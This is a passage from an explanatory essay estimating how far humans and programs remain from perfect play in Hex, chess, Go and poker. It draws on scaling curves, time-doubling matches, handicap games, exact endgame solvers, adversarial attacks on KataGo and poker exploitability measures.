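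A straight line fitted to the rising part would miss that ceiling. On the 9×9 board, a player rated −500 rises to about 0 with ten times the computing power. With a hundred times the original computing power it is still at about 0, while the line predicts +500. Jones tried straight lines first and rejected them because the flat stretches at both ends distorted the slope and the estimate of the computing power needed for perfect play. A model with two flat parts joined by a slope worked much better, but fitting the upper flat part requires data from players that have already reached it.

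Fits to small boards did predict the curves for larger boards well, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more boards. Each additional row and column multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about 7 and widened the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 points. A family of smaller chess-like games with known solutions, if someone could construct one, might therefore work better for chess than extending one curve. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that researchers found the same kind of growth in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago.

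Hex also provides a check on the bound from random play. On the 9×9 board, random and perfect play are about 2,000 points apart. If each player makes 20 moves and only one move is ever correct, the chess calculation gives a bound of about 14,400 points, since the random player chooses from 81 moves at first, then 79, then 77 and so on. The bound holds, but it is about seven times the actual gap. If the chess bound were equally loose, the gap of 24,520 points would shrink to about 3,400, though the two games may differ in this respect.

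It is hard to rate players by comparing them directly with a perfect one. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, rated AlphaZero players by their games against a perfect Connect Four program and found the ratings accurate only for players close to perfection. Weaker players lost so consistently that their scores carried little information. Neumann and Gros solved this by weakening the perfect program to create opponents at every level. Chess has no comparable range of opponents stronger than its best engines.

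### Doubling the thinking time

In chess, researchers can double an engine's thinking time and measure the gain. If the gains shrink towards zero, their sum might indicate how much strength is left. In *Doubling of time control*, fastgm played Komodo 9.3 against itself in eight matches of 3,000 games each, giving one side twice as much time as the other. Going from 10 to 20 seconds per game added 144 points. The gain fell with every further doubling, reaching 51 points for the step from 1,280 to 2,560 seconds. The eight gains added up to 766 points.

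Ajedrecista, a participant in the same thread, fitted a curve that levels off at about 863 points, only 97 above the last measurement. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos derived another rule of thumb for Houdini 3, in which one doubling adds 18,100 / (ln *N*)² points, where *N* is the number of positions the engine examines per move. That gives 95 points at a million positions and 42 at a billion. Once the gain under this rule has fallen to 51 points per doubling, as in Komodo's last match, all later doublings together still add about 1,360 points. Both curves describe the measured gains reasonably well, but one puts the limit 97 points away and the other 1,360. Laskos also suggested that doubling would stop helping Komodo at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, but in *Doubling of time control* he partly withdrew the claim as too general.

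Measurements of newer engines still find substantial gains. Stockfish's developers matched version 17 from 2024 with version 14 from 2021 and gave the older engine up to eight times as long. With four times as long, version 14 gained the following amounts for each doubling:

| Openings | Measure | 10-second games | 60-second games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly balanced | Ordinary Elo | 49 | 26 |
| Fairly balanced | Elo from game pairs with a winner | 66 | 52 |
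| Unbalanced | Ordinary Elo | 62 | 38 |
| Unbalanced | Elo from game pairs with a winner | 72 | 61 |

H. G. Muller objected in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that rising draw rates alone can make the gains appear to shrink. The developers' second measure addresses this by comparing the pairs of games an engine won with the pairs it lost and ignoring tied pairs. Between 10-second and 60-second games with balanced openings, the gain per doubling fell by almost half in ordinary Elo but by only about a fifth on the second measure. More than half of the apparent slowdown therefore seems to come from draws.

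Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, claims that doubling the thinking time used to be worth about 70 Elo points but gains today's top engines almost nothing. Ronald de Man replied that if doubling the time made no difference, neither would halving it, or halving it again. The Stockfish figures do not support Blass's claim about today's engines for games lasting up to a few minutes, though it may be closer to the truth in much slower championship games.

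Even a genuine plateau may reflect a limit of the program rather than of chess. In August 2018, Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported that one of Leela's networks gained only 1 to 7 points per doubling of search beyond 400,000 positions per move. More search could not make up for that network's misjudgments. Stockfish's rating in the slowest games of the Computer Chess Index has risen by 272 points since November 2018, from 3,393 to 3,665.

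## Go measured by handicaps, exact endgames and hostile opponents

Strong chess engines draw most of their games, which hides the differences in their strength. Go avoids this problem because games are scored by points and the usual rules make ties impossible. But Go has no equivalent of chess tablebases, which programmers build by working backward from positions with few pieces. That method doesn't work in Go because players keep adding stones to the board. Evidence about the ceiling in Go comes from handicap games, from special endgames that a solver can analyse exactly, and from programs trained to beat one particular opponent.

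### Points, komi and handicap stones

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, starting with Black. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. When neither side can gain anything more, both players pass, and the player who has surrounded more points wins. Chinese rules also count each player's own stones on the board.

Moving first is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, usually 6.5 under Korean and Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point prevents ties.

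In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones on the board. White moves first and normally receives at most a half point of komi, to break ties. Lantz describes a two-stone handicap in *go lives* as roughly one extra move at the start of the game.

Simple arithmetic converts handicap stones into points. Suppose the fair komi, which would make the game even between perfect players, is *k* points.

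1. On an empty board, whoever moves next is *k* points ahead. If White moves next, Black is *k* points behind.
2. With one black stone on the board and White to move, the game is an ordinary one without komi, so Black is *k* points ahead.
3. That stone therefore moved the balance by 2*k* points.
4. If every further stone is worth as much, *n* stones put Black ahead by (2*n* − 1) × *k* points.

| Black stones, White to move, no komi | Black's lead if *k* = 6 | Black's lead if *k* = 7 |
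|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 |
| 4 | 42 | 49 |

Newspaper reports of a 2026 match played with a two-stone handicap put Black's initial lead at 17 to 18.5 points, close to the lead that a fair komi of 6 would imply.

Handicaps became a useful measure when programs stopped losing games played on equal terms. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016. A later version, Master, beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, and that year AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. A 100–0 score could result from a gap of 1,000 Elo points or 5,000. Increasing the weaker side's head start until the two sides win equally often makes the gap measurable again, as piece odds do in chess.

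### What professionals expected of a perfect player

Before programs could beat them, Go players liked to ask how many handicap stones they would need against God. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005) quotes Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*, which says that most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals, and that one professional reportedly would not bet his life on a game against God without four stones. Among amateurs, a rank corresponds to about one stone. The two figures are compatible, since someone betting their life would want an extra stone for safety.

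A participant in the forum thread *How much stronger can AI be?* remembered Shin Jinseo, now the world's top-ranked player, giving almost the same answer. Shin reportedly said that he was three stones from perfect play but would want four in a game with everything at stake. The participant cited no interview, and another replied that Shin would not say that today.

A three-stone gap means that a top professional loses 30 to 35 points per game to mistakes, or about a quarter of a point on each of the professional's 125 moves in a 250-move game. The estimate was a guess by people who had never faced a stronger player.

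### Handicap games since 2018

Programs soon put the guess to a partial test.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Black's head start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2018 | Master | Aja Huang, an AlphaGo developer | Four stones | Master won |
| January 2018 | FineArt | Professionals, 34 games | Two stones | FineArt won 30 |
| November 2018 | FineArt | Li Qincheng | Two stones, apparently with komi for White | Li won |
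| July 2026 | KataGo | Shin Jinseo, 3 games | Two stones | Shin won 2–1 |

The International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap* reports that FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie in 77 moves on an online Go server, a week after an upgrade. Ke conceded that FineArt could give him two stones and still match him. The same page quotes Huang, a strong amateur, who was surprised to lose slow games to Master with a four-stone handicap in his favor. Because Huang is an amateur, his result does not directly measure the gap to professionals.

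The head start from a two-stone handicap depends on komi. A participant in the forum thread *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) noticed that Li still seemed to be giving White 7.5 komi. If so, and if *k* is 7, Li began about 13.5 points ahead, instead of 21 without komi.

Two stones were too few for the professionals who lost 30 of 34 games to FineArt, and the Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how many they needed. A score of 30–4 corresponds to a lead of about 350 points even after the handicap. The forum user jlt, in *Strength difference between pros in Light of AI* (2022), starts from another player's estimate that playing without komi is worth 150 points, which makes two stones worth 450. FineArt's total lead would then be 800 points, or about 3.2 stones.

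The value of a stone in Elo points depends on who is playing. If a two-stone lead is worth 450 points, it gives an expected score of 0.93. But when Shin began a game against KataGo with two stones in 2026, his reported chance of winning was 99%, presumably an engine's estimate, which corresponds to about 800 points. Accurate players rarely make mistakes large enough to overturn a lead, so the same lead is worth more to them. Between two perfect players, a one-point lead would decide every game. Using 800 points for two stones instead of 450 lowers the estimate for FineArt from 3.2 stones to 2.7. Either way, the program could give professionals about three stones in online games, which is as many as old estimates said a perfect player could give.

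### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. In July 2026 it gave Shin two stones in a three-game match in Seoul. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to the Yangcheng Evening News report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

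Shin lost the first game, resigning after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (Lee, 2026). In the second game, he opened with a long corner sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, which *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (Cheon, 2026) calls the first official win by a professional over KataGo. Shin again avoided fights in the third game and won by 11.5 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (Guancha, 2026) reports that few people in the Go world had expected him to win the match, and that KataGo had previously dominated professionals when giving them two stones.

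The final scores contain more information than the wins and losses. If every mistake costs a certain number of points, then

Black's final margin = starting lead − points lost by Black + points lost by White

In the second game, Shin's lead shrank from about 18 points to 4.5, so Shin lost about 13.5 more points through mistakes than KataGo did. In the third game the difference was about 7 points, and in the first it must have been more than 18 if Shin was right to resign. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* does this subtraction and concludes that the difference depends on style and is largest when the human picks fights. Three games are too few to establish that, but it fits what Shin said after the match, that copying AI moves had led to heavy fighting and quick losses.

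The same equation shows why a handicap measures the margin and not the headroom. Shin's headroom in the second game is the total number of points Shin lost, which equals the 13.5-point margin plus whatever KataGo lost. The final score doesn't reveal KataGo's losses. Shin lost 18.5 points if KataGo lost 5, and 33.5 if KataGo lost 20. The margin is therefore a minimum for the headroom. Even that minimum is a little uncertain, partly because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points on purpose to end a dangerous fight. Those points count as losses in the equation but don't put the win at risk.

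The match doesn't contradict FineArt's results, because the conditions were very different. Shin had hours to think and a strategy designed for the handicap, had trained with KataGo for years, and had lost the first game before finding the right approach. Shin still thinks it is "impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point".

The old estimate of three stones now looks like a minimum for the professionals of 2018, because FineArt already gave them a handicap of about that size and was surely not perfect. The evidence supports a gap of somewhat less than two stones between Shin with five hours on the clock and KataGo at 20 seconds a move. The remaining gap to perfect play is unknown.

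### Why a perfect player might not give the most stones

In a handicap game, White starts from a lost position, so if only the win counts, every move is perfect play, however bad it is. Go's scoring allows a finer measure, because a player can still try to lose by as few points as possible. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) trained a program on 9×9 boards to aim for a high score instead of just a win. The program reached superhuman strength on that board and played well when it gave its opponent extra stones or points.

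Giving a human the most stones takes different play from minimising losses against a perfect opponent. In *3 stones handicap against AI* (2019), the forum user Uberdude expected that an AI trained to provoke professionals' typical mistakes could give more stones than a perfect player could, and joked that "maybe pros are 4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil". Leela's odds versions already do this in chess. KataGo trained against itself, so it has had little chance to learn which mistakes people tend to make. A Go program trained against human play might therefore give Shin more than two stones without being any closer to perfect play.

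### Endgames that a solver can play perfectly

Near the end of a game, walls of uncapturable stones often divide the board into separate regions, and a move in one region has no effect on the others. Mathematicians have a theory for such situations, combinatorial game theory, which treats the position as a sum of small games. Martin Müller of the University of Alberta used it in the 1990s to write a solver that works in three steps:

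1. It finds the stones and territory that are already safe, which shows where the regions begin and end.
2. It searches each region on its own. Either player may move twice in a row there, because the opponent may have replied elsewhere.
3. It compares the moves available in all the regions and picks the one that improves the position most. The size of that improvement is the move's incentive.

Searching each region separately means examining far fewer sequences than searching the whole board. If ten regions have five empty points each, there are about 3 × 10^64 orders in which to fill all 50 points. A single region has only 120 orders, or 3,840 if either player may take each point, so ten separate searches cover 38,400 sequences.

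The order of play matters even in simple cases. Suppose three regions are left, worth 3 points, 2 points and 1 point to whoever plays there first, and it is White's turn. If White takes the 3, Black takes the 2 and White takes the 1, so White gains 2 points overall. If White starts with the 2, Black takes the 3 and White takes the 1, so neither side gains. Real regions are harder because a small move may threaten a large one that the opponent has to answer. Sometimes the incentives of two moves can't be ranked, and the solver has to search ahead to choose between them.

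Müller's solver can handle puzzles with solutions longer than 60 moves, so it can grade KataGo exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) starts from 22 problems in a 1994 book on the mathematics of Go by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem White moves first and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly, so any mistake that loses a point loses the game. The paper adds modified versions of these problems with clearly separated regions, 126 positions from the solver's games against itself, and 371 positions made by removing regions from one of the problems.

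They tested a strong neural network and a much smaller, weaker one, first alone and then with a search of 100 steps, and averaged five runs. The figures show how often KataGo chose a winning move:

| Positions | Number | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 steps | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
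| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The original and modified problems are hard because they usually have only one or two winning moves. Many of the other positions have between four and ten, and these get simpler as the game nears its end. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many moves were correct, as with blunder potential in chess endgames.

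KataGo played White against the solver from positions in perfect games and kept the win in 90.8% of the matches. Haque and colleagues count 109 wins and 11 losses, and report that the solver won all 120 games when the sides were reversed. The paper describes a search of 500 steps for these matches, while the talk describes one of 100. KataGo made some of its mistakes in simple positions, particularly those with long corridors of similar value, where it tended to capture a few stones instead of making a slightly larger move elsewhere.

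### More search did not fix the errors

Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, from 100 steps to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the hard problems. The strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In chess endgames, by contrast, Leela's errors mostly shrank quickly as its search grew.

Two problems show how this can happen. In one, only one move wins, and the strong network gave it a 10% probability, compared with 35%, 17% and 11% for three losing moves. As the search grew, KataGo switched among the losing moves and never settled on the winning one, even after 200,000 steps. It estimated White's chance of winning at 30% to 34%, when the true figure was 100%. In the other, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 steps but switched to a losing one as the search continued. Its estimates for the two moves were so similar that it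 chose between them almost at random.

KataGo's errors come from its network's misjudgements, as Leela's do in chess endgames, and the search can't correct them because the solutions are dozens of moves long. A person who knows the theory can divide the board into regions and count, but KataGo has no step for dividing the board.

The problems give no estimate of human headroom, because they were composed to be difficult and Husna and Müller did not give them to human players. KataGo's mistakes lost few points. Each loss to the solver needed only a mistake large enough to turn a half-point win into a loss, while Shin's mistakes lost at least 7 points more than KataGo's even in Shin's best game. Endgame errors decide games between near-equal opponents, but if a strong program is far from perfect play, they could account for only a small part of the gap.

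The solver also shows why counting disagreements with a strong program measures headroom poorly. In *A ceiling for human expertise*, Leech argues that professionals must make an inferior move at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero's network matched at most about half of their moves. Leech concedes that this treats moves as independent. A more basic problem, as with first-move matches in chess, is that a different move may be just as good. In the simplified positions where one move had the highest incentive, KataGo with search chose a move that kept the result 100% of the time, but chose the highest-incentive move only 74% of the time.

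Match rates measure how closely a player's moves resemble an engine's. Live in the Future cites a 2022 Korean Baduk League count in which Shin played KataGo's recommended move 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5% for professionals. Shin may well be the most accurate human player, but that nine-point gap doesn't measure the distance to perfect play.

### Small boards

Go has been completely solved only on very small boards. On a 5×5 board without komi, Black can win all 25 points. Haque and colleagues also list 6×6 Go as solved, along with 7×7 killall Go, a variant in which Black tries to capture every white stone.

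These results can't be scaled up to 19×19. The first move is worth the whole board on 5×5 but only 6 or 7 points out of 361 on 19×19. Researchers could test methods of extrapolation on a series of small Go boards, as Jones did with Hex, but the gap between 7×7 and 19×19 is wide, and even 9×9, where programs are superhuman, has no published solution.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

A third way to look for errors is to train a program solely to beat KataGo, as Wang and colleagues (2023) did in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their program repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and was rewarded for beating it, whereas KataGo had learned by playing itself. According to Husna and Müller's summary, the program won more than 99% of its games when KataGo used no search, and more than 97% when KataGo used some.

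An early version of the attack exploited an oversight that KataGo's programmer could easily fix. KataGo would pass when it was far ahead, even when passing immediately lost the game. The more important attack exploits the way KataGo misjudges surrounded groups. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and losing that many stones loses the game.

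The attacking program is a poor Go player. Scientific American reports that human amateurs could beat it, and that people could learn its trick and use it against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, beat KataGo in early 2023 using tactics that, according to Asia Business Daily, the attacking program had revealed. Adam Gleave, head of FAR AI, the organisation behind the research, said that the search for blind spots had taken more than a million games and that finding weaknesses had been "surprisingly easy".

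Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They trained KataGo on hand-built positions containing the trap, trained it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and switched it to a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended version. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, though they were harder to find.

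### One scale of strength is not enough

No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A score of 0.97 against KataGo puts the attacker about 600 points above it. KataGo is thousands of points above an ordinary amateur, so the attacker should easily beat any amateur, yet amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker is a real Go counterpart to the chess section's hypothetical player, who loses to a perfect opponent but beats Stockfish every time.

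Another limit of the rating scale is that a large gap in rating can correspond to a much smaller gap on hard problems. In Husna and Müller's test, the strong KataGo network has a self-play rating of 13,489 and the weak one 7,098, so the rating formula gives the weak network about one chance in 10^16 of winning a game. Yet on the 22 hard problems, the networks on their own found the winning move 58% and 40% of the time, respectively. The self-play ratings also come from a separate pool, so they can't be compared with Shin's human rating of 3,697.

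When Go is played without ties, one colour can always force a win, so a perfect player who alternates colours wins at least half its games against any opponent. KataGo won less than 3% of its games against the attacker, so it falls short of that minimum by at least 0.47 points per game, close to the largest possible shortfall of 0.5. Poker researchers call this kind of shortfall exploitability and use it as their main measure.

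The result also bears on Regan's estimate of the chess ceiling, which assumes that Stockfish would score at least 0.25 against every possible opponent. The same assumption about KataGo would have seemed reasonable in 2021, and it was false. Chess engines may be safer, because a chess player can make small errors and still draw, and because they search many more positions. But nobody can infer a score against every possible opponent from a score against the usual ones.

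### How far is left

The three measures describe different gaps, and a program can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Finding | Which gap it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap stones | Shin's mistakes cost about 7 to 13.5 points more than KataGo's in the games Shin won | The margin between a person and a program, a minimum for human headroom |
| Exact endgames | KataGo lost 11 of 120 won positions to the solver | The distance from a program to perfect play, in one small part of the game |
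| Trained attackers | KataGo lost over 97% of games | The distance from a program to perfect play, against the worst opponent found so far |

Handicaps give the best available measure of human headroom in Go. They put the best human at least 7 points, and more likely 10 or more, below perfect play in slow games, and professionals of 2018 perhaps 30 points below in online games. These gaps are large for a game in which experts fight over half a point, and the true headroom is larger by however many points the programs lose through their own mistakes.

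How much the programs lose in ordinary play is still unknown. The endgame tests suggest that they lose little in the last phase of the game. The attacks show that they can lose everything in some positions, but those positions seldom arise unless an opponent sets out to create them. A program that can give KataGo stones without using such tricks could provide a rough upper estimate. KataGo's successors will provide one if they improve enough, much as KataGo now provides a minimum for Shin.

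## Poker and the distance from an unbeatable strategy

No human can match the Go program KataGo on even terms, but it lost almost every game to a program trained only to beat it. Poker researchers have studied this kind of weakness for longer, and they have measured it exactly in one version of poker.

### Why the best strategy includes bluffs

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so a good move stays good even if the opponent expects it. Poker players hold private cards, and a player whose bets always mean the same thing reveals what those cards are.

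A small game described in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) shows what follows from this. Two players compete for a pot of 1 unit. The first receives a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and knows which it is, but the second doesn't. The first player may bet, and the second then either calls, which means matching the bet, or folds, which means giving up the pot. Suppose the bet is 1 unit and the second player knows the first player's strategy:

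| First player's habit with losing hands | Second player's best reply | First player's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never bets | Fold to every bet | 0.50 |
| Always bets | Call every bet | 0.50 |
| Bets half the time | Calling and folding are equally good | 0.75 |

Bluffing at random half the time earns 50% more than always bluffing or never bluffing, and the second player can't prevent this even after learning the exact frequency. The second player's best strategy is also random, because calling half the time makes bluffs worthless on average.

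A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. In two-player poker, perfect play means choosing each action with the right probability in every situation, and the value of the game is an average amount of money.

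Nobody can build a full equivalent of a chess tablebase for poker, because the value of a position in the middle of a hand depends on which cards each player is likely to hold, and that depends on how they have played up to that point.

### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, compared with the value of the game, to its best response. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this has three options:

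- Rock ties half the games, loses a quarter and wins a quarter, for an average of 0.
- Paper wins half, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25.
- Scissors loses half, wins a quarter and ties a quarter, for an average of −0.25.

Paper is the best response, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25 per game. A player who always chose rock would have an exploitability of 1.

A perfect opponent would never expose this weakness, because someone who chooses each option a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of mistake. A value mistake loses money even to a perfect opponent, while a frequency mistake means choosing a sound action too often or too rarely, which costs nothing until an opponent notices. Poker has both kinds, whereas rock-paper-scissors has only frequency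 mistakes.

As in chess, a best response can win more from a flawed opponent than perfect play does, so some researchers build poker programs that deliberately depart from equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), for example, presents a program that uses an opponent's previous hands to adapt to their errors.

### Solving limit hold'em

Texas hold'em is the most popular form of poker. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear on the table in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. In the two-player game, one player must start by betting a fixed amount, the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb when posting the big blind and 500 in the other seat, or 750 on average.

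In the limit version, every bet has a fixed size, which leaves about 3.2 × 10^14 situations in which a player has to make a decision. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) extend their 2015 result, a strategy called Cepheus that comes extremely close to equilibrium.

Cepheus learned by playing against itself and reducing its regret, which is the difference between what an action would have earned and what the program actually earned. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that plays rock against paper scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so the program records a regret of 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next game it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, and it keeps adding up regrets as the games continue. When two copies play each other this way, their strategies keep changing in response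 to each other, but the average of all their strategies approaches one third for each option.

The poker version keeps a separate tally for every action in every situation. *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) introduced a variant that is typically at least ten times faster. It never lets a tally fall below zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time can be played again as soon as it proves useful. Bowling's team ran this variant on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, passing through the entire game 1,579 times.

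They then calculated the exact best response to the finished strategy. It won 0.986 mbb per hand. To decide whether that was close enough to zero, they imagined someone who plays this best response without a single error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of

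5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb

Multiplying by 1.64, the usual factor for a one-sided 95% test, gives a threshold of about 1 mbb. If the flawless opponent's average win is below this threshold, they still have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing a lifetime behind. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially weakly solved", meaning that Cepheus is a weak solution, like the one for checkers, but with a tiny known error.

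The computation also put the game's value to the dealer, who acts first in the opening round, at between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb won per hand. Cepheus confirmed some expert beliefs and contradicted others. It almost never opens by just calling, which agrees with the advice of most experts, but when it is not the dealer it plays more hands than most people do. As with engine moves in chess and Go, a play that differs from Cepheus's is not necessarily an error.

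### Small losses and large weaknesses

With limit hold'em solved, researchers could compare what older programs lost to a near-perfect opponent with what they would lose to a best response.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) | Exploitability (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 26 | 276 |
| Polaris 2008 | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8 | 106 |
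| CFR-BR 2012 | 9 | 37 |

Exploitability was between 4 and 23 times the loss to Cepheus, and the two measures sometimes ranked the programs differently. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than Polaris 2008 did but was nearly twice as exploitable.

Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008. The version that won would have lost 235 mbb per hand to a best response, almost a third of what it would lose by folding every hand. The professionals didn't find its weaknesses, or at least didn't find them quickly enough to win.

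The best available estimate of how far humans are from equilibrium comes from visitors to the Cepheus website. Bowling's team took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each one's hands into two sets. They used one set to sort the players into five tiers and the other to measure results, so that luck would not inflate the top tier's score. The weakest tier lost 225 mbb per hand and the strongest lost 87.

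A player's exploitability is at least as much as any opponent wins from them, so the top tier's was at least about 87 mbb. Multiplying that by the ratios for the old programs would give estimates from 350 to 2,000 mbb, but people may not fit those ratios at all. Most of these players were probably weaker than professionals, since their best fifth lost more than three times as much to Cepheus as Polaris 2007 did, and professionals played Polaris about evenly.

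### A simple test of no-limit programs

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips. The two-player version used in research has more than 10^160 decision points, too many to calculate an exact best response. Until about 2016, the strongest programs solved a much smaller version of the game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised a cheap substitute called local best response. It needs access to the program's strategy and works as follows:

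1. At the start of a hand, assume the program is equally likely to hold any two cards that the tester cannot see.
2. After each of its actions, look up how often it would take that action with each possible hand, and update the probabilities.
3. For each possible reply, calculate the expected winnings, assuming that neither side bets again afterwards.
4. Choose the most profitable reply, or fold if every other reply loses money.

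The test plays legal poker, so a true best response must win at least as much. Even this short-sighted opponent won enormous amounts:

| Program | Test wins using only folds and calls (mbb per hand) | Highest test result (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

All four programs lost more to the test than they would have by folding every hand. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where each match among the top three was decided by fewer than 24 mbb. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to the test. The test won nearly as much when it used only bet sizes the programs had prepared for, so most of the losses came from treating different hands as identical.

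However, a program can be exploitable even when the test does poorly against it. Lisý and Bowling also tried a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only a few bet sizes. Using those sizes, the test lost 536 mbb per hand, although a full best response with the same sizes would have won 90. When they allowed other sizes, the test won 2,403.

### Libratus and its successors

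In 2015, a program called Claudico lost to professionals at no-limit hold'em by 91 mbb per hand. In 2017, Libratus beat four of the best human players by 147 mbb per hand, with a standard deviation of 39. This was a heavy defeat, since Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual winnings at around 50 mbb per hand. The result was much less clear against Dong Kim, who did best of the four and lost by 29 mbb per hand, with a standard deviation of 78.

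These results measure Libratus's margin over four people, not how much it would lose to a best response. Nobody appears to have published a local best-response test of it. Outsiders can't search the match records for weaknesses either, because Libratus's hand histories never became public, according to *Playing the Player* (2025).

In later tests, local best response lost to two other programs that beat professionals, by 383 mbb per hand to DeepStack and 881 to ReBeL. DeepStack, which played 44,000 hands against professionals (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017), works out a new strategy each time it has to act instead of following a stored one. ReBeL extends this idea (*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, 2020). It beat Kim by 165 mbb per hand, with a standard deviation of 69.

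That is a great improvement on programs that lost thousands, but it doesn't show that DeepStack or ReBeL is close to unbeatable. In both tests, local best response could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips, and only in the last two rounds. Local best response had also lost under the same restriction to the program that later proved vulnerable to unusual bet sizes. DeepStack and ReBeL may not share that weakness, since they include an opponent's actual bet in their calculations. DeepStack's developers also proved a limit on how exploitable it could be, but the proof doesn't cover the version that played, which considered only a few bet sizes at each step to save time.

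A more general test trains a program to find the best response, much as Wang's team did against KataGo. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) checked this method on games small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly. In Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards, one learning program lost 0.72 chips per game to a near-perfect opponent. Its exact exploitability was about 2.4, slightly worse than random play, and the trained attacker found 93% of that. Neither the trained attacker nor local best response is always the better test. In a simplified form of hold'em, the trained attacker found nearly all the exploitability of a random player, while local best response found only 65%. Local best response did better against a player who always calls.

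Timbers and colleagues also point out a flaw in exploitability as a measure. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that resigns every game. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. KataGo's exploitability is nearly maximal, but finding its blind spots took more than a million games, so it is much stronger by that standard.

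### Why professionals have no measured exploitability

Computing a best response to a human player requires knowing the probability that they would take each action, with each possible hand, in every situation. We can query a program for these probabilities, but a person shows only one action with one hand at a time, and most hands end before anyone sees the cards. A professional's lifetime of play covers a minute fraction of the 10^160 decision points in no-limit hold'em, or even of the 10^14 in limit hold'em.

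If an attacker needed a million hands to learn a professional's habits, the professional would also have time to notice the losses and adjust. Professionals may be highly exploitable in theory but hard to exploit in practice, because opponents have too little time to learn their mistakes.

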